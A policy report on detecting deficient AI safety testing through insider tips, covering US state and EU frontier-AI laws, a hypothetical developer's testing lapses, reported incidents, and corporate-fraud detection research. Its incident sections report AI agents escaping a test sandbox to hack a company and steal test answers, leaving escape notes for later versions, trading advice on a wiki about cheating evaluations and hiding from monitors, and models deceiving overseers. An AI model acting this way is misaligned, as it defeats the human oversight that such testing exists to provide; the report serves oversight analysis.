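# Whistleblower tips as a way to detect deficient AI safety testing

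## What AI developers must test, and how a lapse can stay hidden

Companies that train the most capable AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. These tests, called dangerous-capability assessments, might check whether a model can coach a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon, or break into a company's network without human help. Developers ran them voluntarily for several years, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now written parts of the practice into law. But developers still do most of the testing on their own machines, and the authorities mostly see what the developers later write about it.

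Developers describe their safety testing mainly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and acting on the results. A system card is published with a particular model and describes the tests and their results. Anyone who wants to know whether the tests behind a system card were done, and done properly, will often have to ask insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and advisers with first-hand knowledge of what the company did.

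### The legal duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

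A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

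SB 53 does not list any tests that a developer must run. The duty to test comes from the developer's own framework, so a company that promises four weeks of cyberattack testing must do four weeks, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" is bound to very little. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. That verification is limited so far, since SB 53 contains no power of inspection and no general duty to hand over raw test results.

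New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, SB 315, use the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those in California and New York. New York requires more detailed frameworks than California. Illinois adds a yearly third-party audit starting in 2028, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the law's other substantive duties also begin that year. The information on penalties comes from DLA Piper's comparison of the three statutes, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General, who receives the audit reports along with the state's emergency management agency, would presumably be the one to sue.

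Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, regardless of what the company has promised. A model enters this class by default at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A Code of Practice gives the details for companies that sign it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories; Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means.

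The Code also comes closer than the American laws to setting a standard for a good test. Evaluators should have adequate computing power and staff, at least 20 business days with the model before release, and, where appropriate, access to a version with minimal guardrails. Signatories should also bring in independent outside evaluators for each new model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and Article 101 of the Act caps the fines.

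| Law | Main threshold | In force | Authority | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Close to California's | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Attorney General, presumably | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
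| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that barely qualifies as large, one maximum penalty in California would equal 0.2% of annual revenue, although a prosecutor might count several violations in one bad release.

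California appears not to have amended SB 53 in 2026. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two other laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations and that AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

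Nine days later, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Newsom asked for advice on amending the state's AI safety laws, including by having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The resulting recommendations, published in November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing from training through deployment. They are still proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to pursue legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

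### How a test can fall short

Deficient testing covers any assessment that a company skipped, cut short, ran on the wrong version of a model, ran too weakly to find the capability, or misreported. Some of these lapses are much easier to see than others, and an invented developer, Tarnwick, can illustrate all of them. Tarnwick's framework promises four weeks of testing on the release version of every model, covering biological weapons and unaided cyberattacks. It also promises to hold back any model that succeeds in at least 20% of its attempted cyberattacks.

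Suppose the cyberattack test is running late, the launch date is fixed, and Tarnwick's release committee (the managers who decide whether a model ships) approves the model without the test. A reader can compare the framework with the system card and notice that a section is missing. Tarnwick can make the omission less obvious by writing that the model is so close to its predecessor that a new test was unnecessary. If the company uses the model only internally, no system card appears, and under SB 53 the state would get only the company's periodic summary. Plenty of insiders would know that the test was skipped: the evaluators who never ran it, their manager, and every committee member who read the file.

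Now suppose Tarnwick starts the test on time but stops it after six days. The system card still has a cyberattack section with a score, and unless the card gives dates or hours, readers can't tell whether the work took six days or twenty. The evaluators and whoever kept the schedule know the test was cut short. Any outside contractors Tarnwick hired also know, because they know when their access began and ended.

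Testing the wrong version is easier to do by accident. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, saving copies, called checkpoints, as they go. Tarnwick tests the checkpoint of 3 March, trains the model for another three weeks on computer-security problems, and releases the checkpoint of 28 March under the same product name. The system card's numbers are all accurate, but they describe a model that nobody outside the company will ever use. SB 53 requires new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a change is big enough to count. The few people who could catch the mismatch include the engineers who manage the checkpoints and any evaluator who wrote down the identifier. A contractor who reached the model through a connection that Tarnwick set up might not know which checkpoint they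 were testing.

An evaluator can also test the right model for the full four weeks and learn almost nothing about what it can do. Drawing out a model's capabilities, which specialists call elicitation, takes effort. Tarnwick's biology team puts each question once to the public version of the model, which refuses most of them. The team counts the refusals as a lack of knowledge, so the system card shows a low score. A serious attempt would use a version that doesn't refuse, give it tools, let it try many times and have a biologist write the prompts. A specialist might grow suspicious if a description of the method is available, or outside researchers might get far higher scores after release.

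Skilled evaluators at Tarnwick would see the problem, but managers and the release committee would probably see only the low score. This lapse is also the hardest to prove, because competent testers disagree about how much elicitation effort is enough. A company that sincerely and reasonably believed its low score could rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. An insider who reports weak elicitation is reporting a professional judgement, and the company will have its own experts who disagree.

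Misreporting is simpler. Tarnwick runs 40 cyberattack attempts and the model succeeds in nine, or 22.5%, which is above the threshold. Someone reclassifies three of the successes as technical faults and drops them from the count. That leaves six out of 37, about 16%, and Tarnwick publishes a system card stating that the model stayed below the threshold. The card looks normal, but it contradicts the test logs. The evaluators who ran the attempts know this, as do the people who drafted the card and whoever asked for the change. The release committee may have seen either figure.

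The false figure is the clearest breach of SB 53 among these lapses, since the ban on misleading statements applies whatever the framework promises. Whether the other lapses are breaches depends on the framework's wording. If Tarnwick had promised only "appropriate testing before release", the six-day test and the early-March checkpoint might have broken no rule in California, however poor they were. Audits have the same weakness. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards.

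### Why nobody outside complains

A detection channel is a route by which an authority first learns of a breach, such as a tip, an audit, an inspection or a press report. In many fields, the injured party provides one by complaining, as an investor does after losing savings or a driver does after an engine fire.

Skipping a test injures nobody right away, and Tarnwick's customers still get a model that works as advertised. Tarnwick itself does not know what the test would have found. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, no harm follows and the lapse may never be discovered. If the model has the ability, a stranger may use it months later to harm people who have never heard of Tarnwick's framework and could not connect their injury to a missing test.

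Incident reporting does little to expose deficient testing. Under SB 53, a developer must report deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A badly run test is not on this list, and even an event with a victim can fall outside the rules. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal test escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that no disclosure duty in California applied and that OpenAI revealed the event itself. Unlike that hack, a skipped test leaves no victim who knows about it and can complain. Hugging Face's chief executive was publicly calling for compulsory disclosure by 3 August.

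Outsiders can find some lapses without an insider's help. Researchers can compare system cards with frameworks and spot a missing section. Starting in 2028 in Illinois, auditors with access to internal material could find a shortened test. However, DLA Piper notes that the developer may redact the audit report before sending it to the state, and that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. In Europe, the AI Office can request information and access to a model. All of these methods work better when someone has told the investigators where to look.

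A tip is information about possible wrongdoing that a person gives to an authority. It is credible when it is specific and checkable enough for the authority to open an inquiry. An official can do almost nothing with "Tarnwick cuts corners on safety." But "The cyberattack scores come from the 3 March checkpoint, the public has the 28 March one, and the evaluation log records both" is a credible tip, because an official can confirm or refute it by demanding one log.

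Governments can encourage people to come forward by offering a reward, usually a share of the penalty collected. They can also forbid retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, harassment or any other penalty for reporting. American law also allows the qui tam suit, in which a private person, the relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. An authority can also improve its intake, meaning how it receives, sorts and assigns tips. How much of what regulators learn about deficient testing would have to come from insiders, and which of these measures lead insiders to report it?

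## How lapses in AI safety testing have come to light so far

The public record of lapses in AI safety testing is short and begins in late 2022. Insiders told journalists about some lapses, outsiders found others by reading what companies had published, and no publicly known case began with a tip to a regulator. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

### GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022

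Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. According to Microsoft, a review includes working out what the model can do. In late 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 before the board had approved it.

OpenAI insiders told The New York Times about this in 2024, about a year and a half after it happened. According to a later New Yorker investigation, as relayed by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

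The chatbot was publicly visible. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered its odd behaviour months before it made headlines elsewhere. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". But users could not see which model was answering, or whether a committee had approved it. Microsoft's own account of its safety policies would not have helped either, because in it the company states that it put GPT-4 through the board's review, which may well be true of the worldwide release.

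Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Until then, the public had the insiders' word against Microsoft's denial. In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell described the episode in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes Campbell as saying that the model posed no huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology grew more powerful. No authority appears to have acted, and in 2022 there was no AI safety law to enforce.

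In the same months, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to the New Yorker reporter Ronan Farrow, whose account appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The public heard about the episode only years later. If Farrow's account is right, a single request for documents exposed the misstatement. A director can make that request at any time, but SB 53 gives California no power of inspection.

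### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had compressed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. One source complained that managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A company representative agreed that the testing had taken only a week but said this was enough time to finish it. When an allegation is about time, the two sides often agree on the main fact, as they did here, and disagree about whether it matters. Many of the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass.

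Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's public documents, since the company did not publish GPT-4o's system card until August. The story prompted concern in Washington, and five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices the same month it ran. No authority appears to have opened a case over the tests themselves.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had launched ChatGPT through deceptive practices and disregarded warnings about potential harms, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The harms in the complaint, which include mass shootings, self-harm and addiction, all have victims, unlike a week of hurried tests.

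### Late documents at Google and xAI, 2025

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (another name for a system card) about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a public commitment on transparency.

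Musk's company xAI took longer, publishing the model card for Grok 4 in late August 2025, about six weeks after it released the model in July. In the meantime, safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI for releasing a model of that size with no account of its testing. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had run dangerous-capability assessments.

Anyone could see both gaps on the day of release without an insider's help. Outsiders could not tell whether the tests were missing too, because a company that has tested properly but is slow with its paperwork looks the same, for those weeks, as one that has tested nothing. An insider could have settled the question, but none did so publicly. The commitments were voluntary, and no regulator appears to have penalised either company.

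### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law, based on OpenAI's published documents.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman had described an OpenAI model as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could find no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. SB 53, the California law, required OpenAI to implement them if it had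 promised to do so.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company called the wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. It had also concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

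The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Much of this dispute was about the meaning of a published sentence, which outsiders could assess for themselves. But they could not find out how demanding the proxy tests were, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group had doubted the result. An insider's tip would have been most useful on those two questions, and a prosecutor could have checked it against minutes and test logs.

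The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. It appears to have announced nothing since. The complaint shows how quickly an allegation can follow a release when the case is based only on documents, but it has not yet produced a visible result.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's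 *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), and Jain spoke to the Journal directly.

OpenAI ran the tests and found a problem, and managers held the model back at some commercial cost, so this case should not be counted as deficient testing. Unlike in the GPT-4o story, a named executive was willing to discuss the results.

A company doesn't need to publish a system card for a model it never releases, so without the Journal's report and Jain's answers, outsiders might have learned little about why the planned model didn't appear. If the managers had overruled the researchers and kept using the model internally, outsiders would have had to ask the same people about it.

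### The Hugging Face intrusion and the German wiki

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is relevant here because state prosecutors used information that unnamed sources had given a news agency. The hack itself was a failure of containment, and a dangerously uncontained test can still be a serious attempt to measure what a model can do.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters that block high-risk activity in its products. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, broke into its production database and took them.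 A week later OpenAI said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave a less flattering sequence, drawn from people familiar with the investigation and from Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf:

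- around 9 July, the agent tried to leave its test environment;
- from 11 to 13 July, it was inside Hugging Face's systems;
- on 16 July, Hugging Face published a post about an attack by an autonomous AI agent;
- over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, OpenAI staff found signs of the escape in their logs;
- around 20 July, the two companies spoke about it for the first time.

Two of the sources said that OpenAI realised only after the Hugging Face post that its own agent was responsible. The two accounts can both be literally true, since OpenAI's staff did find the evidence in their own logs, but they give very different impressions of how well the company was watching.

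The sources also described earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One person said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Four people said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Reuters could not establish whether the earlier incidents were linked to the July agent. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name one when asked.

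The sources were right on the main point. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had not known about the breach until a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the analysis could not settle what had happened in earlier tests.

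Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure and ten after the Reuters report. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including any internal complaints about testing safeguards. They demanded that nobody at OpenAI face retaliation for protected whistleblowing. They also asked the company to stop this kind of hacking evaluation until it could show that it can run one responsibly.

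The attorneys general argued that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks", quoting the Reuters report on the notes, the disconnected monitors and the overloaded staff. Information from unnamed sources therefore reached law enforcement through a news article. Reuters had written that it could not link the earlier incidents to the intrusion, but the attorneys general left out this caveat when they listed the incidents as red flags in their letter. If the sources had gone directly to a prosecutor, the prosecutor could have asked them which test was involved, when it took place and who else saw it.

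The fifteen states did not include California, New York or Illinois, the three with frontier AI laws. The signatories cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes instead. In their letter, they make demands and threaten penalties if records disappear, but the letter is not a finding that OpenAI broke any law. The intrusion also led other companies to disclose similar breakouts. Anthropic and Meta did so within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web.

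OpenAI had said less about an earlier episode. For roughly two months, its agents had used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming wiki, as a message board to trade advice on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations and hiding from human monitors. An outside research group, the Nightingale collective, traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, and the group inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down.

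*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. It denied that company lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

The outsiders could count edits and infer that OpenAI knew, while the employees could say that it knew and for how long. This division of labour seems likely to recur. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The EU's AI Act allows 15 days to report most types of serious incident, so without that date outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, or whether the Commission heard before the press did. Two members of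 the US Congress had asked OpenAI in the summer about any similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said that it had refused to answer.

### Warnings that name no particular test

Several insiders spoke out in the autumn of 2026 without alleging that a company had skipped or falsified anything. News reports often call these insiders whistleblowers. The insiders may be right about the danger, but an authority could not open an inquiry into deficient testing based on their statements.

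Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of general risk in a statement on X in early September and in testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October. AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that Coxon told the council that the leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them, and are behaving recklessly given the stakes. A council member could respond by supporting a new law, but a prosecutor would have no specific lapse to investigate.

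David Robinson warned about OpenAI's culture after leaving the company. He had led transparency work on its safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

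Robinson wrote twelve system cards, so few people could be better placed to know whether a card matched the tests behind it. If Robinson told an authority that a named card gave the wrong figure, that tip would be about as credible as any could be. A complaint about pace and attitude, even from Robinson, is much weaker evidence of a breach, although it might help an inspector decide where to look first.

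*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, also warns of general risk but is more closely related to testing. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, or that wrote misleading accounts of their own reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, some tests may be less informative than they look, even when evaluators run them conscientiously. But the sources identified no test that either company had skipped, shortened or misreported.

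In response to Axios, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. With two dozen sources, the mood is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance, but their accounts together still don't amount to a credible tip.

### The cases by channel

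| How it came to light | Case | Alleged problem | Delay before the public knew | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, through the press | GPT-4 in Bing, India (2022) | Use before the safety board's approval | About 18 months | None known |
| Insiders, through the press | GPT-4o (2024) | Tests squeezed into a week | Two months | Letter from five senators |
| A director's request for documents, then the press | Features of an OpenAI model (2022) | Safety approval misstated to the board | Years | None known |
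| Outsiders reading published documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Model card about three weeks late | None | Letter from British parliamentarians |
| Outsiders reading published documents | Grok 4 (2025) | Model card about six weeks late | None | None known |
| Outsiders reading published documents | GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Promised safeguards apparently missing | Days | California will not confirm or deny an investigation |
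| Press report, confirmed by the company | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | None: OpenAI tested the model and held it back | None: before the planned release | None known |
| The victim, then the company, then sources in the press | Hugging Face intrusion (2026) | Loss of control during a test | Three days to the victim's post, eight to OpenAI's | Letter from 15 attorneys general |
| Outside researchers, and insiders through the press | German wiki (2026) | Agents cheating in tests; no public disclosure | About three months after moderators began deleting pages | European Commission received a report, date unknown |

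Six of these nine cases allege a fault in how a company assessed a model or reported on it. Insiders exposed three of the six, and readers of documents exposed the other three. These numbers are too small to give a reliable ratio, since one more leak or late model card would change it. Other industries have far larger counts of who detects wrongdoing.

Outsiders raised problems faster than insiders did, and they caught missing documents or mismatches between two published ones. Insiders supplied facts that no published document contained, such as a missing approval or a week of rushed tests. All three insider cases concern OpenAI, which may be due as much to its fame, its feuds and its many departing employees as to its testing. Anthropic, Google and Meta could have better practices, or their staff could be less likely to speak out.

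The table also includes only lapses that somebody detected. It has no case of a company testing the wrong checkpoint, getting a low score through weak elicitation, or dropping successes from a count without saying so. Such lapses may be rare, or they may happen regularly while the few people who know about them keep quiet. The nine detected cases don't show which is true.

Most of the insiders took their information to journalists, partly for practical reasons. Before 2026, California had no frontier AI law in force and so no obvious official to contact about a rushed test, and some people leaving OpenAI had signed exit agreements that restricted what they could say. Taking information to someone other than a journalist can also lead to people losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported OpenAI's statement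 that three employees had broken its rules on confidential material. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three, all safety researchers, had allegedly given the material to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI described the matter as a breach of trust and company procedure.

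The table lists no tips to regulators, but this does not show that none were made, because authorities usually keep tips confidential. California's Attorney General would not even say whether an investigation existed. An insider may have reported a deficient test to California or EU authorities this year without the public knowing yet.

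## Who uncovers corporate fraud: employees, auditors, regulators or journalists

Researchers have far better data on corporate fraud than on AI testing. They have sorted hundreds of frauds by who exposed them, and one team has also estimated how many went unexposed. In both of the main counts, employees are an important source of exposure but account for well under half of the cases.

### Large American companies, 1996 to 2004

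The best-known count is in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the finance professors Dyck, Morse and Zingales. They started with 2,171 class actions that shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so the professors thought it very unlikely that a serious fraud would surface without one. They worried more about including weak suits. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. Then they removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with a few other types, which left a final sample of 216. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so these are alleged frauds.

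For each case, the authors searched news archives, found about 800 articles, and used them to identify who had started the exposure of the fraud. They sometimes credited someone other than the best-known whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out when her information appeared. A research assistant and at least one author coded each case separately, and a year later the authors recoded every case without looking at their earlier coding. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the moment the authors identified as the start of the exposure, which suggests that they usually identified it correctly.

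Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reasons to stay hidden, so the researchers reassigned a case to them if bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke. This raised their total from five cases to 22, so most of the cases credited to them are based on trading patterns and not on any record of who told whom.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the fraud, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues divide the other 152 as follows.

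| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other government or self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | 10 | 7% | 6% |
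| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees come first, but their lead is small, and their share drops to 12% if cases that companies exposed themselves are included. The SEC and other official bodies together exposed 30 frauds, four more than employees. The authors point out that an industry regulator can come across securities fraud while using its powers to demand information for another purpose. California's Attorney General has no comparable routine access to AI developers under SB 53.

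The figure for employees is probably too low. The authors credited a journalist only when the article cited no source, not even an anonymous one. By this rule, the insiders who told The Washington Post about GPT-4o's rushed tests would count as employees. But if an employee tipped off a reporter and the article didn't mention them, the journalist would get the credit. The authors acknowledge that this biases their count against employees.

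Dyck and colleagues argue that employees uncover the most fraud mainly because of what they know. Employees learn about fraud in the course of ordinary work, while outsiders have to go looking for it. But employees lack a good reason to speak up. More than a third of those who exposed a fraud hid their names. Of those who were named, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities as a result.

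### The difference in health care

The US government pays a large part of the country's medical bills, so an employee who knows that a health-care company is cheating the government can often bring a qui tam suit and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Most employees in other industries did not have this option during these years.

Employees exposed seven of the 17 health-care frauds in the sample (41%), compared with 19 of 135 in all other industries (14%). Dyck and colleagues considered whether something other than money could explain the gap. Employees in heavily regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what the executives are doing. Neither factor eliminated the gap.

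This is decent evidence that rewards bring employees forward, but it covers only 17 frauds, so the true share in health care could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds.

The authors also argue that the rewards did not produce a flood of baseless claims. Their filters removed 13 of 30 suits against large health-care companies, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere. But shareholders filed those suits, so the comparison doesn't measure how many worthless reports employees sent to the government in the hope of a payment, which an authority considering rewards would want to know.

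### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud, finds that tips play a much larger role. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the newest edition of the *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, and external audit only a few per cent. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

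Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and anonymous tipsters 14%. Employee tips therefore uncovered about 24% of all cases (55% of 43%), or about 30% if every anonymous tipster was really an employee. Writers sometimes quote the 43% as if it were the employees' share.

The cases are also unlike a developer hiding a bad test. ACFE asked its examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only frauds that people had committed against their own employers. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. In 90% of the cases, somebody had stolen or misused the employer's assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are the nearest equivalent to a false system card.

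In most of these cases, the employer is the victim and wants to hear from its staff. Of the whistleblowers who did not use a formal hotline, 32% went to their direct supervisor, the most common choice. If a supervisor at Tarnwick, the invented developer, had dropped three successful cyberattacks from the count, an evaluator who did the same would be reporting the omission to the person responsible for it.

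ACFE found that a typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one, although organisations with a channel may also be better run in other ways. Even 11 months would be slow for AI. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra eight months after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a tip that arrived after a year might concern a model that few people still used.

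### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Both counts leave out frauds that never came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there were. Its method depends on the sudden end of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of America's large listed companies.

After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar frauds. The study looked at frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003. It compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors.

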